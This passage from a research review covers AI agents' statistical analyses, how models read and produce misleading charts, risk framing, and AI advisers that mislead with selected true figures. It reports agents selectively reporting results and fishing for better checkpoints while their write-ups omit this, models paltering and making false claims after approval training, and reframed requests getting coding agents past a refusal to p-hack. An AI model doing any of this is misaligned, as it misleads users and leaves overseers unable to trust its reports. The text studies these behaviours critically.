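The 86% somewhat overstates the quality of the original analyses, because another AI agent had already repaired the faulty statistical methods it found. The human experts also often disagreed with one another, and individually they passed 69% of reports on average. But the review missed the bias mainly because reviewers saw a summary of one analysis, about as detailed as a published paper. They could judge whether that analysis was defensible, but not why the agent had chosen it over the others it had tried. Bertran's auditor, which read the whole record, rejected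 more than half of the runs in which the agent had been told to search for support.

### Exploration and selection

Each of Miao's agents worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at all the results so far and decided what to try next. It then selected one of the 100 models as its main finding. The agents logged every step, so the researchers could see when the bias arose.

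In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis. The gap widened again when each agent picked its main finding, which was closer to its assigned belief than the average model from its last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

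One pair of agents shows how exploration can go wrong without any obviously bad decision. In a simple model, both found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent opposed to immigration described this as a consistent negative effect. The agent in favour said differences between countries had probably distorted the result and decided to adjust for them. Adjusting for stable differences between countries is a standard step, and across all the agents' analyses it made a positive result slightly less likely. The agent's bias was in questioning an unwelcome result more closely than it would have questioned a welcome one.

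The agents also used different measures of immigration. Using the stock of immigrants (how many live in a country) tended to give negative results, while using the flow (how many arrive) tended to give positive ones. Agents in favour of immigration had about twice the odds of using the flow. Engzell's objection seems to apply here too, since the effect of the stock and the effect of the flow are different questions. But when Miao and colleagues made every agent estimate the effect of the stock on one combined measure of welfare support, a similar gap remained.

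A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68 for all 100 models. A human analyst would need days of work and considerable skill to search as widely.

### Why other experiments found smaller shifts

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same immigration data to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an opening sentence saying that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

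| Study | How agents received the belief | Search before reporting | Effect of belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Added to the end of the instructions | Up to the agent | Modest |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | One opening sentence | Up to the agent | None detected |
| Miao and colleagues | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | 100 models, then a choice of one | Opposing conclusions |

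Several differences could explain why belief mattered so much more in Miao's experiment. Its agents had to produce 100 varied models and then choose one, which created many opportunities for bias. They were also told to recall their perspective in each round and to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. The treatment was therefore not quite "belief alone", although no agent was told to find a particular answer.

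The studies also made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which would probably produce a smaller gap. Alizadeh's figures for estimates also average every model in a run, so they would not show any bias in which model an agent put forward. An experiment that kept Miao's 100 models but dropped the reminders would help distinguish between these explanations.

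Telling agents to find support for a hypothesis had a stronger effect in Alizadeh's experiment, but only on one agent. When the prompt told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of runs whose verdict supported it rose from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex's verdicts hardly changed.

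Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to runs with no stated rule for what would count as support, but their own figures make this doubtful. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis, but so did at least six of the eight runs with one.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, summarise an experiment by Asher and colleagues that may explain some of the variation. Two coding agents refused when asked directly to search for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct. When the researchers described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out and produced inflated estimates.

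Balani and Panda's own experiment gave a language model a finished summary of results, so it had no choice of analysis to make. They collected 480 responses to four kinds of data under four kinds of instruction, and used another language model to judge them. With neutral instructions or a request for honesty, the model rarely misreported the findings. When they told it to look only for weaknesses, it wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. The model's tone changed more readily than its conclusions. When they asked it to find signs of significance in a large study that had found no effect, it never misstated the conclusion, but in 90% of responses its tone was more positive or more negative than that of a neutral summary.

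A presenter can get the answer they want without mentioning a belief, because an agent can give different answers to the same request. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models' analyses varied even between runs with identical settings. Claude Code's analysis supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of Alizadeh's neutral runs, so someone who repeated the request until they got that result would need about ten runs on average, which would cost about $17 at Miao's price per run.

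### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports all the results. A specification curve plots such results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* places both in a long tradition of checking whether a result holds under different assumptions.

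Suppose the eight analyses of the drug trial show reductions in deaths of 4%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 38% and 45%. The two highest figures come from the analyses that excluded patients who stopped taking the drug and counted only deaths from the disease. A manufacturer could accurately advertise the 45% figure. A reader who saw all eight would learn that the drug probably does some good, but that a large benefit depends on those two choices.

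The main difficulty is deciding which analyses are defensible. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that the method assumes every included analysis is correct. Including poor analyses can make a sound result look fragile, and omitting good ones can hide a result's fragility.

Gao and Xiao divided the work between AI agents to limit this problem. One agent listed the possible analysis choices for a published study, and another removed the invalid ones before anybody had seen a new estimate. A third ran the remaining analyses, and a fourth checked its work. They applied the method to ten papers from a leading management journal, for tens of dollars each, and reproduced the original estimates in all ten. For two of the papers, no valid analysis gave a significant result in the published direction.

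Those two papers may still be right. The second agent also chose how to calculate statistical uncertainty, and in three of the ten papers it rejected the method behind the paper's main result. The original researchers might disagree, perhaps with good reason. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) extends the approach to 324 finance papers. It also fixes the list of analyses before any agent estimates an alternative, so agents can't choose analyses by their results, but the list may still be a poor one.

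A reader may also struggle to draw a conclusion from hundreds of estimates. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) asks what anyone should conclude from a "glorified robustness analysis" and warns that nuance could be lost when an AI system runs it.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose summarising a multiverse with a single number, the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone might have run. To calculate it, they take a sample of defensible analyses, find the share with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, and double the smaller share.

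Suppose a company reports that its tutoring programme raised test scores by 9 points. Of 200 defensible analyses of the same data, 4 show a gain of 9 points or more. The smaller share is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.04. The m-value describes how the result varies across analyses of the same data, whereas the p-value describes how it might vary if the same analysis were repeated on new data. A significant result with a small m-value is fragile, because most other analyses would have shown a less striking effect.

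A small m-value does not prove p-hacking. If analysts picked at random from the same 200 analyses, about 5% would get an m-value of 0.05 or less.

The m-value also depends on which analyses are in the sample. Suppose the 200 analyses all used mathematics scores, and somebody adds 200 that use reading scores, 26 of which show a gain of at least 9 points. Now 30 of the 400 analyses, or 7.5%, show a gain that large, and the m-value rises to 0.15, although the company's result and data are the same. A company that chose the sample could make its own result look typical by adding analyses similar to the one it reported.

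Miao and colleagues used their agents to build a sample of 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, for about $100. The estimates were negative in 71% of them. The central 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so for this question the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than chance variation in the data did.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams' analyses had been typical of the sample, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among analyses with significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

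Another explanation is that the agents didn't try everything that people do. About 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that no agent had used, and Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of choices than human teams had. A narrower sample of analyses makes ordinary human results look extreme. Miao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different company's AI model and got very similar m-values, but that doesn't rule out this explanation if AI models tend to make the same choices.

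The agents' instructions also affect which analyses they run. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that Miao's agents varied their analyses along seven dimensions set in advance, while Bertran's had more freedom. When Bertran and colleagues tried to sort their agents' choices into a fixed list of categories, about a third of the choices did not fit.

Even with an ideal sample, the m-value measures only how typical a result is, and a typical result can be wrong. If most analyses of the kidney stone data ignored stone size, an analysis that correctly accounted for it could have a small m-value.

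## Language models reading and producing charts and risk figures

People often show a language model a finished chart and ask what it means. If an upside-down axis misleads the model, its answer can pass the false impression on to a reader who never looks at the chart. Researchers have tested whether models can answer questions about a misleading chart, notice without a hint that something is wrong with it, and identify the distortion once told there is one. These are different skills. Most of the models tested were released between 2023 and 2025, and the newest in the studies below date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better.

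### Answering questions about misleading charts

Early models scored about the same as guessing on questions about misleading charts. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the models answered 26.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 25.6% for guessing. They answered about half of the questions about ordinary charts correctly.

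On one of the tests in that study, people scored 80% with ordinary charts and 39% with misleading ones, while the models scored 52% and 24%. People's scores fell by more points (41, against 28 for the models), but both groups lost about half of their correct answers. The two groups also had trouble with different kinds of chart. When charts showed values as areas, people were right 91.5% of the time and models 7.4%. When charts had two vertical axes, people were right only 16.1% of the time and models 35.5%.

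Models have since become much better at reading charts. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash outperformed people on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test. Misleading charts still caused errors. In *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 70.5% of 305 questions about such charts correctly. It gave the wrong answer suggested by the distortion in 19.3% of cases and made some other mistake in the remaining 10.2%.

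A model that misreads a misleading chart might have misread an honest version too, so its error does not prove that the distortion misled it. For *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) therefore drew each of 800 charts twice, once faithfully and once with one of eight distortions. They asked ten models the same neutral question about both versions, such as how steep a trend was, and collected over 16,000 answers on a seven-point scale.

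Inverting the vertical axis, so that rising values look like a fall, significantly shifted the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing a line chart affected nine, and truncating a bar chart's axis affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most robust, with significant shifts for three of the eight distortions. Significance here means that a model's answers moved consistently and doesn't measure how far they moved.

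### Noticing a distortion without a hint

The questions in that experiment did not mention deception, so any warning was unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 charts. None of the five open-source models did, though all five were small.

A model that reads charts well may still be poor at spotting what is misleading in them. Seto and colleagues asked the three models that had outperformed people whether charts contained misleading elements and, if so, which, without telling them what to look for. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but all three did poorly.

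### Flagging misleading charts and false alarms

To test whether a model can detect misleading charts, researchers need charts whose faults they already know. They can collect real charts and ask people to label the faults, or write a program that draws charts and inserts a chosen fault. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) used both methods.

The Misviz dataset has 2,604 real charts, of which 69% are misleading. The misleading charts came from an earlier research collection, a website called WTF Visualizations and a Reddit forum for ugly charts. The ordinary ones came from a forum for beautiful charts. The labels cover 12 kinds of distortion, and annotators with doctorates agreed only moderately about which ones were present. A companion synthetic set has 57,665 charts based on tables from Our World in Data. Its labels are certain, but its charts look more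 alike than real ones do. A classifier trained on the synthetic charts named the exact distortion in 69.5% of new synthetic charts but only 12.3% of real ones.

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) tested 16 models in April on 2,336 tweets containing pandemic charts, half of them misleading. The tweets came from the collection by Lisnic and colleagues, so the faults include bad reasoning, such as cherry-picked dates, as well as bad chart design.

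A model that flagged every chart would catch all the misleading ones, so a model's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from each model's published results and the share of misleading charts in each set.

| Model | Charts | Misleading charts flagged | Ordinary charts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Misviz | 90% | 31% |
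| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Misviz | 94% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | Misviz | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Pandemic tweets | 86% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Pandemic tweets | 99.7% | 99% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right about 74% of the Misviz charts, but calling every chart misleading would have been right 69% of the time.

GPT-5.4's flags would be even less reliable outside the test. Half of the tested tweets were misleading, compared with 24% (2,373 of 9,958) in the original collection. Among 1,000 tweets with that mix, GPT-5.4 would flag about 205 of the 238 misleading ones and 508 of the other 762 if its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same. Only 29% of the flagged tweets would be misleading.

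The tweets were probably a harder test than Misviz. People had posted Misviz's ordinary charts as examples of good design, which makes them easier to tell from the bad ones. The models also had definitions of the 12 distortions. By contrast, a tweet with cherry-picked dates may contain a well-drawn chart.

Blasilli and Angelini describe the models' judgements as unprompted, but they told the models that the chart might or might not be misleading and asked them to decide. This may have encouraged false alarms. A model asked only to explain a chart might raise fewer false alarms, but might also miss more of the misleading charts.

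They also tried 130 charts from a gallery of known visual lies, and GPT-5.4 flagged 92% or 94% of them, depending on how the request was worded. They interpret this as correct detection rather than indiscriminate flagging. But the gallery has no ordinary charts, so this test can't show how many ordinary charts GPT-5.4 would also flag.

### Naming the distortion

A model can correctly flag a chart as misleading but misidentify what is wrong with it. GPT-4.1 flagged 94% of the misleading charts in Misviz but named the exact set of distortions in only 53.6% of them. The highest rate of exact matches was o3's 58.8%. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts. In 14, it had misapplied a definition, for example by treating two lines as two vertical axes. In 10, it had misjudged the size of a bar or slice.

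Telling a model that a chart is misleading does not fix this. When Blasilli and Angelini told models that a tweet was misleading but not why, most models attributed the problem to the choice of data almost every time, even when the fault was in how the chart was drawn. When the researchers supplied the list of errors, most models' explanations varied about twice as much from one kind of error to another, but the models no longer had to detect the errors themselves.

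The hint that a gallery chart was misleading also led the larger models in particular to rate deliberate deception higher as an explanation, although the chart contained no new evidence about its author's motives. A reader who asks a model "Why is this chart misleading?" may therefore get an unwarranted accusation of paltering.

### Extracting the data or redrawing the chart

Many chart distortions disappear when the numbers are in a table. One fix is to have a model extract the data from the image and then answer from the table alone. Another is to redraw the chart from the extracted data with standard software, whose default settings do not invert axes or space their labels unevenly.

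Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues tested six ways to help three mid-sized models from 2024 answer questions about misleading charts. Having the models answer from a table extracted from the chart, instead of from the chart itself, raised accuracy by 15.4 to 19.6 points. Redrawing the chart gave smaller gains, which were significant for two of the three models. The other methods, such as warning the model about the distortion or adding the extracted table alongside the original chart, were not effective, apparently because the model could still see the misleading chart.

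Extracting a chart's data into a table introduces errors, and answering from the table reduced accuracy on ordinary charts by up to 8.5 points. A model that gained 19.6 points on misleading charts and lost 8.5 on ordinary ones would be more accurate overall only if more than 30% of the charts were misleading (8.5 ÷ 28.1). Redrawing the chart caused no significant loss, so it is safer when most charts are ordinary.

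These gains may not carry over to newer models. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried the same two fixes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from 2025, the table raised its score by only 3.6 points and redrawing lowered it by 1.3. They argue that a list of extracted numbers loses the chart's layout, so a model can mistake an axis label for a data point.

Their own method keeps both kinds of information. One step examines enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes for anything odd, without access to the question, so the question cannot influence what it finds. Another extracts the text and numbers. A final step compares the two sets of results and must explain why the answer suggested by the distortion is wrong.

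| Model | Accuracy on misleading charts | With the two-path method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.6% | 60.7% |
| o4-mini | 55.1% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5% | 81.3% |

Extra training on similar charts raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 74.4%, above that of an unaided Gemini 3.1 Pro. The starting score of 45.6% may be too low, because another table in the same paper lists 52.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B without the method. Using that figure would reduce the method's gain before the extra training from 15 points to less than 9.

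The method also scored 94.3% on 122 ordinary charts, and its designers conclude that it does not make models too suspicious. But they compared it with a different model, one specialised for charts, which scored 88.5%. A fair test would have compared the same model with and without the method.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, likewise have a system extract structured information about a chart before answering. They measure how far a distortion moves a model's answers from the faithful reading, allowing for mistakes the model would have made anyway. The method lowered this score from 0.099 to 0.024 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It helped most of the models they tested, and the stronger ones gained most.

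### Charts that models produce

People can also use language models to make misleading charts. In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) had models redesign bar and line charts, without changing the underlying data, to push readers towards a particular wrong answer.

The researchers then tested how well 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read charts. The redesigned charts reduced the models' accuracy by 17.2 points on average, with losses ranging from 4.4 to 26.6 points. On charts from two other collections, the average loss was 11.9 points.

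The redesigned charts also misled people. In a study with 48 participants, those who saw ordinary charts answered 88.3% of questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for those who saw the redesigned ones. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues describe this as about 73% lower odds of a correct answer. The absolute difference was about 16 fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

Some of the redesigned charts were probably confusing rather than deceptive. Stacking the bars cut the models' accuracy from 66.1% to 24.6%, so at least 63% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Yet only 20% changed to the wrong answer that the design was meant to produce. Some of the other errors may have come from a different misreading, but many may have occurred because the models couldn't read the chart.

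The attacking model's skill also made little difference. Its charts reduced one model's accuracy by 25.3 points, while randomly chosen distortions reduced it by 22.7. A person with ordinary charting software could do similar damage, so a language model mainly adds speed.

A safety instruction forbidding manipulation did not reduce the attacks' success rate in any of three settings. Another defence, training a small model on misleading charts, made it better at reading new ones from the same source but reduced its accuracy on ordinary charts by 11 to 24 points.

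There is little evidence on how often models produce misleading charts without being asked to. *ChartAttack* cannot show this, because it instructed its models to mislead. *DEEPCHART* (2026) concerns how faithfully models turn data into charts, but a chart can match its data exactly and still mislead.

Models could plausibly distort charts without being asked to. They often draw charts by writing code for Matplotlib, a standard plotting library. By default, Matplotlib starts bar charts at zero but fits the axis of a line chart to the data, so a model could produce a line chart with a truncated axis that no one chose. Researchers could measure how often models distort charts by giving them neutral requests, counting the distortions in the results, and comparing them with charts made by people.

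### Equivalent wordings of a probability

A treatment with a 60% chance of success has a 40% chance of failure, so advice about it should not depend on which figure the patient mentions. In October, Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether seven models' advice changed with the figure given (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 2026). They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. Each model answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action twice, once given the chance of success and once given the chance of failure.

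The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases but reversed it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. In most of the changes, mentioning failure instead of success moved the answer from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Changes short of a reversal still matter, because a patient might well decline a treatment after "no" but ask for more information after "uncertain".

The average also hides large differences between models.

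| Model | Answers that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 21.6% |

Without GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven, the average would be about 27%.

Some of these changes could be random, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment three times with three of the models and more conversational prompts. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% when it differed, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

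The best fix was to convert every probability to one standard form that gives both figures, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. This reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. It also removed almost all of the difference in how risky the models rated the action. Telling the model to work out both figures and ignore the wording still left 22.8% of answers changed.

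The standard form was bound to help, because it removes most of the difference between the two prompts. The result is still useful, since software could convert the prompts before the model gives any advice. But consistent advice can still be bad, and a model that always answered "uncertain" would pass this test perfectly. Most of the scenarios had no correct answer, because they did not say how much the person valued success or feared failure.

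Zhang, Cui and colleagues also stated the probability in every scenario, so they did not test whether models ask for a missing baseline risk or look it up. A good adviser would do one or the other if a patient asked about a drug that "halves the risk of death", because that phrase does not give the baseline risk.

### Putting risks into words

Models may also have to describe a numerical risk in words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models in July on 100 simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood. Each prediction was a list of 100 estimates, which might cluster tightly around 5% or spread widely around 55%. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

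The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. GPT-5.4 also used likelihood phrases with close to the meanings that experts give them, and was off by 8 percentage points on average. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

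The models' certainty scores are low partly because the researchers ranked certainty by the amount of evidence that each simulated prediction represented, not by how widely its estimates spread. Ranking by spread raises GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57. Difficulty with arithmetic does not seem to explain the low scores, because giving the models summary figures instead of raw estimates did not improve their scores.

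Models also lost points for leaving phrases unused, although some phrases hardly fitted the predictions. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it was reasonable to avoid "completely uncertain". But that was about ten times the standard deviation of the most certain predictions, and the models still used mostly middling phrases, such as "somewhat certain", across the whole range.

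## AI advisers that select true figures

Suppose an official must choose between two AI systems that do the same kind of work, and asks an AI adviser to compare their safety records. The adviser has this table, in which an incident is an error serious enough to need a report.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 24 |
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Hours of operation | 50,000 | 60,000 |
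| Incidents per 100,000 tasks | 3 | 4 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The adviser could write either of these summaries:

- "Over 1.6 million tasks, system A had 25% fewer incidents per task than system B."
- "Over 110,000 hours of operation, system B had 33% fewer incidents per hour than system A, and fewer incidents in total."

A summary favoring system A can truthfully cite its lower incident rate per task, and one favoring system B can cite its lower rate per hour, because A completes 20 tasks an hour and B only 10. An official with a million tasks to complete should expect 30 incidents with A and 40 with B, so the rate per task is more useful. The rate per hour would matter more if incidents came from running time rather than from tasks, as security breaches might. An adviser that preferred B could also truthfully play down A's advantage as 1 incident in 100,000 tasks. Both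 summaries omit that neither difference is statistically significant, with only 54 incidents in all.

### The argument from a ban on falsehood

A rule against false statements would allow both summaries, and some researchers worry that it might even encourage this kind of selection.

1. A developer or customer trains or instructs the adviser to bring about some outcome, such as a sale or a high rating from the user.
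2. The developer forbids false statements, and enforces the ban by checking statements one at a time.
3. For many decisions, several true descriptions of the evidence lead readers to different choices.
4. The adviser can produce these descriptions, and training or its own reasoning leads it to favour the ones that bring about the outcome.

If all four conditions hold, the adviser will tend to give advice that is true but slanted, because the ban on lying allows it.

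Experiments on relative risk support the third premise well. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 50 tests of deception in language models, gives some support to the second. All 50 test for made-up content, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. A developer that relied on these tests would mostly catch lies. But the argument fails to the extent that developers can train models to leave readers with an accurate overall impression.

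### Training on approval

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This could slant a model's answers without anyone intending it. Suppose shoppers ask about a cheap phone with a good screen and a poor battery. If they rate the answers before using the phone, they will probably prefer one that mentions only the screen. Training then makes such answers more common, even though the model has no plan to sell phones.

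Shi and colleagues call this behavioural deception, as opposed to strategic deception, in which a system selects a misleading output because it serves an objective. Either process could produce the same sentence, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one did. An adviser that had only picked up the habit would not be paltering in the strict sense, but language model researchers often use the word for any answer that misleads with partial truths.

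*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models paltered, meaning they misled with true statements, before and after training on human feedback. In its main test, an AI assistant helped a user choose a product. The assistant had information about the products' features, while the user saw only the prices. Another model, o3-mini, checked each response for paltering.

| Test | Content | Increase in paltering after training |
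|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 1,200 shopping scenarios | 57.8% |
| BullshitEval | 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant | 7.9% |
| Political Neutrality | Political opinions, rights and conspiracy theories | 4.1% |

The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether these are relative increases or percentage points, which matters a good deal for the 57.8%.

The results support the idea that training on approval encourages misleading truths. The experiment did not ban falsehoods, so it doesn't show that such a ban turns lies into misleading truths. Outright falsehoods also became more common. When the assistant had information that a product lacked the feature the user wanted, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims did, so training seems to have made it less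 truthful rather than less able to tell what was true.

Paltering was also linked to worse purchases. Responses with paltering scored 0.49 points lower than others before training, and 0.89 points lower afterwards, on a measure of how well users' choices turned out, with other kinds of misleading language held constant. After training, paltering was linked to a larger loss than any other kind. Some of the gap may come from the products rather than the wording, since an assistant has more to leave out when a product is bad.

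The AI judge is another weakness. Human raters barely agreed on which responses were misleading, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. It was therefore reliable when most raters agreed, but in many cases they did not.

The models Liang and colleagues compared before and after training were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024. They also tested some larger models without retraining them, asking them to serve both the user and a company with its own interests. This second test is closer to the argument's first premise, and in it paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7%.

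### Telling a persuasive model to stay accurate

A more direct test is to give a model a goal, forbid falsehoods and measure how much it still influences people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in one of the four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it.

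| Instruction to GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for it | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May lie | 22.8% | 11.9 points up | 12.9 points down |
| Must use accurate and truthful arguments | 5.9% | 4.55 points up | 11.0 points down |

The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief in the theories by nearly two-thirds and made no significant difference to the effect of arguments against them. So the model did not fully make up for the banned falsehoods by selecting true claims.

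Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, and excluding them implies a rise of about 8 points in the rest. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the reduction, and the failures to argue for the theory account for the remainder.

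Costello and colleagues interpret the remaining 4.55 points as a sign of paltering, in which the model emphasised suggestive facts and left out context. True claims probably caused much of this effect, but not necessarily all of it. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, and 5.9% of these were false. If every claim had the same chance of being false, about half of the conversations contained at least one false claim. The quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy still raised belief by 5.1 points, which supports the paltering interpretation, but a conversation with a high average can contain an influential falsehood. A better test would include only conversations with no false claims. Another AI system checked the claims and may have missed some false ones.

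The experiment may understate how much a slanted adviser could mislead people with ordinary statistics. About 91% of the theories were false, and it is hard to support a false theory with true facts. In the two-system comparison, each choice has a true figure in its favour, so an instruction to stay accurate would not weaken either summary.

However, a model may not pursue the goal it is given. In another experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to persuade. Its developer had evidently made it resist promoting a false conclusion, which goes further than banning false sentences. The experiment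 does not show whether it would also resist choosing between two true accident rates, since neither choice need be false.

### Slanted reports that nobody requested

In those conversations, the researchers supplied the aim of misleading people, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which nobody did. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The agents then wrote up their results.

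When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. One of Fable 5's notes explains that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up referred to this repetition briefly, and Sol's left it out altogether. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye judge that these descriptions "weren't directly untrue" but left out the facts that mattered.

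A reader of either write-up would have been like someone who sees one analysis out of a hundred. Epoch AI's researchers could correct the misleading impression because they had the transcripts and could check every result. They say it is unclear whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or inconsistent. The case involves only two agents and one task, so it can't show how common such reports are. But the agents were recent and capable, unlike the small models in the shopping test.

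Models can also change the slant of a text without pursuing any goal. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed in 21.86% of cases, ranging from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the kind of text.

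Most of these changes were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1% of the news summaries and at most 4% of the review summaries. The changes also did not consistently favor sellers, since the most common one in reviews was from positive to neutral. Some may be errors by the classifying model. All four models tested were old or small even when the study appeared, and Alessa and colleagues did not measure anyone's decisions. The study is therefore better evidence that summaries change the sentiment of the original text than that they influence what people decide.

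### How slanted summaries affect readers

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results about disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none.

| Outcome | Effect of a summary stressing benefits | Effect of a summary stressing harms |
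|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 standard deviations more favourable | 0.27 less favourable |
| Intention to act | 0.09 more favourable, not significant | 0.21 less favourable |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 more favourable, not significant | 0.23 less favourable |

According to the paper's abstract, summaries moved all three outcomes towards their own stance, although only the summaries about harms had a significant effect on intentions and policy support. These effects are small, but a search engine shows its summaries to many people.

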